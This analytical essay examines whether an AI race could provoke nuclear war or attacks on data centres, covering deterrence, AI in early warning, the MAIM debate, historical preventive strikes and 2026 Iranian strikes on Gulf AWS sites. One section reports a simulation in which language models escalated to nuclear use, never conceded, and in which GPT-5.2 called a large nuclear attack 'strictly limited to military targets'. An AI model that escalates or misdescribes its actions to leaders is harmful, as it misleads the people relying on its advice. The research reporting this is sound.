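The best argument against Fearon is that the threat might develop faster than a defender could respond. A new missile submarine takes about a decade to design and build, but the threat might develop within months if AI research accelerated as sharply as Aschenbrenner expects. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against an unchanged force, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. But a government can send bombers into the air and missile lorries out of their bases within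 hours, and it can build decoys much faster than submarines.

Quick ways to protect a nuclear deterrent are often dangerous. Bombers that fly with nuclear weapons on board sometimes crash. Fearon notes that a state worried about hackers could program its missiles before launch so that they need no further orders, but then nobody could call them off. A lead in AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving the leading state any usable advantage.

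Even a very successful first strike might not be worth attempting. China has about 600 warheads and the United States about 3,700, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). If an American first strike and missile defences together stopped 99% of the Chinese warheads, six would get through. Few leaders would think control of China's AI industry, or even of Taiwan, was worth the loss of six cities.

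A leader who already expected a nuclear war might reason differently, because losing six cities is far better than losing hundreds. Fearon thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely but worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike and is tempted to go first. AI could strengthen that temptation by making a first strike look more effective, even if it could never make one safe.

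Whether an AI lead would be decisive depends largely on how vulnerable each nuclear arsenal is. The United States, Russia and China have enough warheads and ways of delivering them that a rival with a lead of months looks very unlikely to be able to disarm any of them. Smaller arsenals may be less secure, especially if their owners depend on one kind of weapon and respond slowly.

### AI in warning systems and nuclear command

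AI could also contribute to a nuclear war that neither side planned. Nuclear forces might use it to detect an attack, advise leaders during a crisis or order a launch. Public debate has focused on AI ordering a launch, which is probably the use governments are least likely to adopt.

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human to remain involved in nuclear decisions. In late 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have authority to launch nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is keeping this promise, but AI Frontiers gives a more convincing reason to expect leaders to keep control of the decision: they trust their own judgement and don't want to give up the most important decision they could make. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000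 published Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions, though an army would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

Leaders have sometimes come close to letting machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. As far as outsiders know, it still relied on a few officers in a bunker. A government that feared a sudden AI-assisted attack on its leaders would have the same reason to build something like it.

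AI is more likely to be used in early warning, where computers already sort signals from satellites and radars. But real attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a system detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. A better system would raise fewer false alarms, but there have been no nuclear attacks between great powers to train it on, and an enemy might learn how to fool it.

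In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The system had probably registered sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov had a few minutes to decide, and he could draw on general knowledge about war that the software lacked. If an AI had checked the satellite data and reported 99% confidence in the attack, he might have found it harder to disagree.

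### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model that advises leaders could mislead them even if it has no control over weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how such models reason about nuclear crises. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

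Payne based the two countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta has a larger army and 347 warheads. The instructions describe Beta's leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. The games used seven kinds of crisis, including a dispute over resources and a fear that the other side was about to strike first.

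In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only descriptions of them, without numbers ranking them by severity. To imitate mistakes in war, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Only the player whose action had changed knew it was an accident.

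In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use against military forces. In 76%, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack or went further. All-out attacks happened only three times. Gemini chose one, and the other two happened when accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. Payne says in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but his main text makes clear that it didn't.

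No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option any model used was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the opponent back down. The other side reduced its own escalation after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

Deadlines appeared to matter a great deal. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, while describing the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned its caution from training in which people rated its answers, and that pressure can override it, but he can't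 prove this without access to OpenAI's records. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories in which they appeared.

The 95% figure has spread without its context. AI Frontiers reports that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which sounds as if they did so in nearly every decision. It also says a New York Post headline was accurate in claiming that AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. No humans played Payne's game, so it can't show how models compare with humans. Payne does cite an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and others, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

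The rules of the game also favoured escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference between the two actions was larger. A side won outright when its lead in territory reached five points. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a player could in principle destroy its opponent and win. A real leader who did that would expect the other side's surviving submarines to fire back. A researcher could test how much of the aggression came from the models and how much from the rules by having people play the same game, or by changing the scoring so that any nuclear attack was likely to lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities.

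Payne warns that 21 games are too few to make many of the findings statistically secure, and newer models may behave differently. He also had models play against themselves, which showed how much the choice of model could matter. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played a different crisis for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear threats and alerts.

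The experiment is poor evidence of how governments would behave in a crisis, but useful evidence about the advice their leaders might get. Leaders have families and voters, and fear probably helped Kennedy and Khrushchev to compromise in 1962. If an army found a model cautious in calm scenarios, it could not assume that the model would stay cautious when an officer typed that there were ten minutes left. Nor could it assume that the model would suggest a concession, because none of the three models in the experiment ever did.

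### Why people remain the main danger

AI Frontiers argues that fear of machines starting a nuclear war distracts from the ways AI could lead people to start one, the first of which is the race itself. Before the First World War, Germany built 17 large warships to Britain's 29, or 59% as many, and its fleet still fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. Leaders today seem to believe that a country with 59% of its rival's AI ability would be helpless. The RAND study and Fearon's chapter give good reasons to think this is wrong between nuclear powers, but the belief can still make governments hurry.

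The second concern is error. AI makes it easy to produce false videos and reports, and American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them. Armed forces are also preparing to deceive each other's AI, and nobody knows how two military AI systems will interact when they first meet, probably in a real crisis. Confident mistakes about a new technology can be worse than ignorance. Before 1914, many European generals believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and trench warfare showed that they were wrong.

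The third is the loss of time. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to decide whether a nuclear attack is real and how to respond. According to AI Frontiers, hypersonic glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, could reduce this to less than ten minutes. They fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but AI can help them steer around radars and stay hidden until they are close. But satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches them, so a government would probably know that something was coming without knowing where it would land.

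People under such pressure tend to settle on the first plan proposed. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's advisers suggested many of their most dangerous ideas in the first few days and later had time to reject them. AI Frontiers therefore recommends that governments limit hypersonic weapons before they worry about AI that launches missiles, and that they teach political and military leaders what AI can and cannot do.

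Such teaching would be hard to base on good information, because nobody can count AI as they count ships. The less leaders know about how a rival's AI would perform in a war, the more they have to guess. If they wrongly guessed that the rival was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they could attack for that reason.

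## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI project

A government that believed its nuclear weapons would soon be useless might attack, but it could also wait, negotiate, spy, speed up its own AI work or copy its rival's. Before attacking, it would have to believe that the attack was likely to work and that it could tolerate the response.

### A condition for preventive attack

A preventive attack makes sense to a government only if the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the loss it expects to bring on itself:

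*r* × *s* × *d* × *L* > *C* + *e* × *W*

- *r* is the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival's project will succeed if nobody interferes.
- *s* is the chance that the attack works.
- *d* is the share of the feared loss that a successful attack averts. A short delay averts only a small part of it.
- *L* is the loss the government fears if the rival succeeds.
- *C* is the direct cost of the attack, including weapons, exposed agents and sanctions.
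- *e* is the chance that the attack leads to a major war.
- *W* is the cost of that war.

Suppose the government puts *L* at 100 and *W* at 1,000, meaning it considers a major war ten times as bad as losing the race. These figures and those in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| | Bombing | Covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 |
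| Expected cost | 2 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 52 | 1 + 0.002 × 1,000 = 3 |
| Worthwhile? | No | Yes |

For a state considering bombing a rival's AI project, the expected harm to itself is more than four times the expected benefit, almost entirely because bombing has a one-in-20 chance of starting a war. Sabotage is less likely to work and achieves less when it does, but it is worthwhile because it is 25 times less likely to start a war.

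Now suppose the government becomes convinced that a rival's superintelligence would end the country's independence, which the government considers as bad as a major war. *L* rises to 1,000 and the expected gain from bombing rises to 120, while the cost stays at 52. Bombing now looks worthwhile, although the data centre, the missiles and the likely response are unchanged.

With these figures, sabotage is worthwhile once *L* exceeds 60, and bombing once it exceeds about 433. But sabotage remains the better option until *L* reaches 700, after which bombing is best. A government that fears losing more therefore has reason to start higher on the escalation ladder.

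The condition is crude because it compares attacking only with doing nothing, when a government might do better to wait a month and learn more. It also becomes useless if *L* has no limit. If *L* were a million, even an attack with one chance in 10,000 of averting the loss would have an expected gain of 100, and a government could justify almost any attack. If Fearon is right that a lead in AI is unlikely to defeat a nuclear deterrent, a well-armed nuclear power has much less to fear from losing the race, so its *L* is much smaller.

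### What a government can know about a rival's project

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, doubts that governments could estimate *r* well enough for MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage, to work. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project and start a conflict. The opposite mistake would be to miss a new design that lets China reach superintelligence first.

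Chips and data centres are easy to count, but progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to see from outside. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials and many leading developers. Arnold also points out that at least a dozen American laboratories work on frontier models, some of them at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service has many places to watch. Chinese companies often publish their models, which helps outsiders follow their progress, but their laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate. Either government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced.

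In the sabotage example, an attack is worthwhile only if *r* is above 0.3. A state that misread an order for chips and raised its estimate of *r* from 0.2 to 0.5 would change its decision. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to panic and attack, and so decides to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that all this would be true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Khoja works for Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. They agree that poor visibility might lead a frightened state to attack too early, and see this as a reason for inspections and talks about what each side would tolerate. They also think there would be time to react, because most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

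MAIM's defenders are right that it did not create the problem, but deterrence also requires a government to notice the dangerous project and leave the harmless ones alone. Arnold notes that some of the inspection tools they rely on do not exist yet and may arrive too late. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of a paper on the AGI race, uncertainty might strengthen the pressure to act, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger that is unclear or distant.

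### When the danger arrives by degrees

An AI project, unlike a nuclear attack, grows gradually. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that the leading country could exploit this. If it added chips steadily and made each training run only slightly larger than the last, no single step would give its rival a good reason to attack.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, is reassured by how gradually he expects superintelligence to arrive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects it to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make new products. If he is right, no government will face a moment when it must attack or lose everything, and the loss it fears from any one step will be small.

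But a government may consider what the steps add up to. If a total loss of 1,000 arrives in 100 equal steps, each step is a loss of only 10, and bombing a data centre to prevent one step would gain just 1.2. A government that weighed each step separately would end up accepting the whole loss. Once it noticed this, it might decide to act early, while its rival's lead was still small.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line, which they call "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI carries out with no human involvement. If a very large number of AIs in a rival country were designing their own successors, they think sabotage would clearly be justified. They concede that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would be useless, but argue that a threat can deter without being exact. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack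 on essential infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about NATO, which has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before an allied country shoots it down.

These comparisons are only partly convincing. A failed power grid or an aircraft over Poland is easy to see, but the share of a company's research done by AI is hidden from outsiders. Full automation may also arrive gradually, with people approving decisions that they no longer really make. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, worries that the final stretch might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could support an earlier red line with a wider safety margin. That would help, but both governments would have to agree on the line and accept the inspections.

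### Whether an attack would achieve enough

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued soon after the MAIM paper appeared that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that a country under attack might move its AI work into hardened underground data centres or spread it over many sites. Either move would lower *s* and *d* and so weaken the reason to attack.

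Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest data centres use too much power and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A country could eventually protect itself, but doing so would take money and time that it needed for the race.

Much of this disagreement is about the purpose of the attack. Stopping all AI work in the United States might well require hundreds of strikes, whereas delaying one large training run might require only one. Delaney counts an attack as serious if it delays American AI by at least six months. A six-month delay would almost close the gap for a country seven months behind, but only if its own projects continued undisturbed, and the victim would have strong reason to disrupt them. Even so, Mueller notes that a country that was losing the race might gladly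 accept damage to its own projects in order to do greater damage to its rival's.

Making attacks harder to carry out may leave governments safer or more frightened. Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody expects an attack to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that rivals would see heavy fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance. They think a country that fortified its data centres and refused inspections would confirm its "belligerent intentions".

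That inference is dangerous because a country might build the same defences purely out of fear of sabotage. Ordinary security and backup sites make a country harder to attack and, unlike a huge underground data centre, do not alarm its rivals much.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A threat is easiest to believe when the government making it would gain by carrying it out. A threat of sabotage is therefore believable on the figures in the table, but a threat to bomb is not. The threat to bomb becomes believable too if the rival knows that the government expects to lose everything.

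Delaney gives two reasons to doubt that China could make such a threat convincingly. It has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. Its long-range missiles also carry nuclear warheads, so the United States could not be sure that an incoming one was conventional. If these doubts raised *e* for bombing from 5% to 20%, the expected cost would be 202, and bombing would be worthwhile only if *L* exceeded about 1,683, which means China would have to consider losing the race much worse than a major war.

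Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a further difficulty with threatening an attack. A government loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it may as well keep going and hope that no attack comes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter without retaliation, even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. A worried government could start with mild interference and escalate gradually, which would show that it was serious. They think MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race whatever the consequences, because the rival would have to spend heavily on defence and might choose safer methods of research. This answer is reasonable for mild interference, which is cheap and already fairly common between states. It is less convincing for bombing, which a government is more likely to need if the rival is determined.

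Delaney gives rough odds for each step of the argument. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of successful deterrence. The chance of serious Chinese attacks is 42%, which includes a 17% chance that the United States does not back down afterwards. These are one researcher's guesses, but if they are roughly right, there is a substantial chance that MAIM would fail.

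In his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three strategies for preventing such attacks. A country can protect its AI projects, which lowers *s* and *d*. It can threaten to retaliate, which raises *C* and the risk of war. Or it can reassure its rivals, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans, which lowers *L*. He warns that a country cannot do all three fully at once. It cannot defend its data centres while also leaving them exposed to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. He adds that protection works poorly when an attacker risks almost nothing, because it may as well try even if it will probably fail.

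### What nuclear history suggests

Governments have faced a similar choice about whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme. In 1981, Israel bombed and destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq was already fighting Iran and could do little in return, and no wider war followed. But in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had only been drifting towards a bomb before the raid, and that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined programme. If so, the raid increased the danger of an Iraqi bomb over the following decade.

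The best-known case of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged roughly 1,000 of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. Iran replaced the machines and continued its programme without going to war over the worm. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and both went to war with Iran in February 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their claim that states will sabotage a project they fear, but it weakens the hope that sabotage will make bombing unnecessary.

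The United States also considered attacking stronger countries and decided against it. In the late 1940s, some American officers wanted a preventive war while the Soviet Union still had no atomic bomb. Harry Truman's government refused, in part because it had few bombs and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, officials reviewing American strategy considered preventive war again and rejected it.

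John F. Kennedy's officials then studied strikes on China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about joint action. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's article "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (*International Security*, 2000) describes the debate. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, advised against a strike because a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than people feared, the United States might not know where all the sites were, and China could rebuild. In the terms used above, he thought *L*, *s* and *d* were all too low. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's government decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

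In 1969, during fighting on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China had a small number of nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union did not attack the sites.

In these cases, attackers struck countries that could do relatively little in return and left great powers alone. That suggests the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres. But American leaders could accept a Soviet or Chinese bomb because their own nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. A government that expected superintelligence to make its weapons useless could not count on deterrence. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps also examined attacks on nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they had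 fought the target before, had very different foreign policy interests or faced a highly autocratic government. The United States and China have very different interests and fought each other in Korea.

### RAND's six routes to war

A preventive attack is only one way AI might lead to war. In July 2025 Mueller and three RAND colleagues, Zachary Burdette, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, examined six in "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't", an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND later summarised:

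1. AI makes a country so much stronger that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
2. A country attacks to stop a rival from gaining that much strength.
3. AI lowers the human and material cost of war, so leaders become more willing to start one.
4. AI causes unemployment and unrest, and leaders attack another country to distract their own people.
5. A military AI system does something nobody intended and starts or worsens a crisis.
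6. AI gives leaders false information or very aggressive advice, and they misjudge the situation.

The four authors think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to keep crises from getting worse, nuclear weapons make aggression extremely dangerous, and institutions and human oversight reduce the risk of accidents.

History supports the first two reasons, since direct wars between nuclear powers have been rare and limited. Human oversight is a less certain safeguard, especially if armed forces adopt new models as hastily as Hegseth wants. The six routes may also combine. An AI system might misclassify an ordinary failure at a data centre as sabotage, and leaders already afraid of falling behind might believe it.

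The article is also about major war, so it doesn't rule out smaller attacks. Mueller writes in his own chapter that great-power wars are the easiest to deter because everyone knows how much harm they would do. Limited attacks seem safer and easier to hide, and a small war can grow into a large one. RAND's optimism about major war is therefore compatible with regular sabotage of AI projects, which might sometimes escalate.

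Burdette and Demelash study the second route more closely in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They too consider war unlikely, but they think a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This may be surprising, since the country that is behind has more to fear.

One possible explanation is that a country with AGI knows the technology is possible and may believe it would help with both attack and defence. If the country puts *r* at 0.9, *s* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.6, with *L* still at 100, the expected gain is about 43. If it also thinks the risk of a major war is only 2%, the expected cost is 22, and bombing looks worthwhile even without an extreme fear of losing. These figures are illustrative too, and a country that had just built AGI might badly overestimate what it could do. But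 the danger of attack may continue after someone wins the race, and the winner may be the attacker.

Burdette and Mueller contributed to several of these studies, and Mazarr is a colleague, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. However, the studies do not all use the same method. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, uses game theory and finds that the growing dangers of misuse and loss of control could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

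### Why beliefs may matter more than capabilities

Leaders may be wrong about any of the estimates in the condition. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because its leaders thought Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

Mueller expects no AGI before the 2030s and thinks armies and economies would need more than a few years to use it widely. But he thinks the risk of war depends less on the true rate of progress than on what leaders believe about it. If Chinese leaders expected a decisive defeat in the race, he thinks they might feel as desperate as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when they saw no tolerable alternative and started a disastrous war.

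So far, neither government seems to think this way. According to Mazarr, American officials assume the United States is ahead and will stay ahead, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which adoption matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. These doubts make an attack less likely for now, but they could also make a sudden American advance more frightening, because Chinese leaders would have had less time to prepare.

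Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. He recognises that the American government has little control over this, because AI companies make large claims to attract investors. Chinese officials can also read warnings meant to persuade Americans to race, such as Aschenbrenner's warning that superintelligence could locate every missile submarine.

In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) asks whether experts should tell policymakers how powerful AI might become or mostly avoid the subject. Silence might keep leaders calm for a while, but they would then have to learn about the technology in a crisis. A better approach is to explain both what AI might do and how uncertain those predictions are, including the reasons to think nuclear deterrence would survive.

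Two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether faster AI development is safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long stretch before AGI when nobody knows what rivals can do, so faster and more open development might make war less likely. Miles Brundage thinks haste is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which fierce competition tends to discourage. Without openness, faster development would give leaders less time to correct their mistakes and no better information about their rivals.

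### Stealing a model instead of destroying it

A country that is behind may prefer copying its rival's work to attacking it. Mueller suggests that China could let American companies make the expensive discoveries, steal or imitate the results, and then try to put them to better use. Under this strategy, attacking American laboratories would destroy the source of the technology China hoped to copy.

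Theft also makes an attack less attractive by reducing *L*. If Chinese leaders expected copying to halve their losses from an American victory, *L* would fall from 100 to 50. Covert sabotage would then no longer be worthwhile, because it would gain only 2.5 at a cost of 3. Delaney thinks that if China could keep stealing advanced models while AI research accelerated, the United States might never gain a decisive lead, and China would have no need to attack.

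Even with a stolen model, China might still fall behind, because it has much less computing power and could run fewer copies. Theft can also damage trust. Arnold notes that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to win, so the espionage that is supposed to make MAIM stable could also speed up the race. A victim that found an intruder in its network might not know whether the intruder wanted to copy the model or destroy it.

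Better security may therefore make Chinese sabotage more likely, because it would remove theft as an alternative. It would also protect American models from criminals, terrorists and foreign armies. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about Russia, which has a weak AI industry. If Russia lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models, it might prefer war. The United States could reduce this danger by giving rivals some legitimate access to the benefits of AI as it made theft harder.

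### Taiwan's chip factories

The AI race could also contribute to a war that began over something else. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, which China claims. A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could cut off the supply to American developers without any attack on an American data centre.

On its own, this would be a poor reason to attack Taiwan. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, and a war could bring in the United States. China would be unlikely to capture a working industry, because the factories depend on foreign equipment and on engineers who might leave or refuse to help. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so the United States is slowly becoming less vulnerable.

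The factories could still influence a government that was already thinking about war. Many people in Taiwan hope the factories help protect the island as a "silicon shield", because China buys chips made there and the rest of the world would suffer if production stopped. American export controls may weaken that protection. If China can buy fewer advanced chips from Taiwan, it would lose less if the factories closed and might gain more by denying those chips to the United States. This effect is probably small compared with China's political aims in Taiwan and the risk of fighting the United States, but a more intense AI race would strengthen it.

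A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects elsewhere. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force concessions. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting.

A government that would leave a rival's data centre alone in peacetime might bomb it during a war. In peacetime, it has to consider the whole risk of starting a major war. Once the war has begun, only the additional risk matters. If bombing the data centre raised the chance of an even worse war by 0.5%, the expected loss in the first example would fall from 52 to 7, which is less than the expected gain of 12. Iran was already at war when it attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

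## What the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres show

The United States and Israel started bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. Within about two days it had damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage over the internet. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, nobody had used physical weapons against a public cloud service before.

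### What Iran hit and what Amazon lost

AWS divides its data centres into regions, and each region into at least three "availability zones" with their own power and cooling. Drones hit sites in two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone strike near a site in Bahrain damaged it, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

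Accounts differ on the timing of the strikes. RUSI places the two strikes in the UAE before sunrise on 1 March and the damage in Bahrain later that morning or at about the same time. Amazon logged the first impact at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time (4.30 p.m. in the UAE), according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates the other two strikes to 2 March. Amazon's log is probably the best guide to the first strike. The company wrote only that "objects" had hit the building, and took nearly 36 hours to mention drones, according to The Stack.

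The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply. Firefighters then shut off the remaining power, including the generators, and water from fire suppression did further damage. About 60 AWS services failed or ran badly, which disrupted banks, payment systems and delivery apps in the region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the disruption as local and limited, whereas *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) refers to "global disruptions". Most of the failures that other outlets describe were in the Gulf.

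AWS designs its regions to survive the loss of one zone, not two. Suppose three zones share the work equally and each normally uses two-thirds of its capacity. If one fails, the other two can take over all its work by running at full capacity. If two fail, the third can do only half the region's work.

Nobody has confirmed any casualties at the three sites. Amazon did not say whether the strikes had injured staff. When the American defence news site DefenseScoop asked, a spokesperson referred it to the company's public updates.

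Amazon's estimates of the recovery time kept getting longer. In early March it expected a "prolonged" recovery. On 30 April it said restoring the UAE region would take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. Amazon is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

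### Later strikes and threats

On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who run much of the country's missile and drone programme, named 18 technology companies as targets. They called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026).

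Amazon's operations in Bahrain suffered more damage the next day. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, cites a Financial Times source who blamed an Iranian strike. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. Amazon later acknowledged losing a second zone there in April, which took its whole Bahrain region offline. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, mention damage to an Oracle data centre in Dubai around that time, but the evidence for Amazon's losses is much stronger.

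The Guards' most dramatic claim has little support. On 21 July they said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain, in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports that nobody could independently verify this, and Amazon's status page did not mention it. Even if the missiles did hit, Amazon's Bahrain region had already been out of service since April.

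The threats have continued. On 30 November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-linked data centres in the Middle East if the United States ordered new strikes. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes him as promising the "greatest economic crisis of the century".

### Whether Iran meant to hit them

The accounts of the first strike in Bahrain can be reconciled, but they don't establish whether Iran was aiming at Amazon's data centre. Amazon reported a drone strike "in close proximity" to its building, and RUSI writes that debris from a nearby strike did the damage. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars news agency claimed the attack on the Bahraini site was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work.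 RUSI attributes a similar statement to the Revolutionary Guards. Iran might have aimed a drone at the data centre that missed or was shot down nearby, or it might have aimed at something else and claimed the damage afterwards to look capable.

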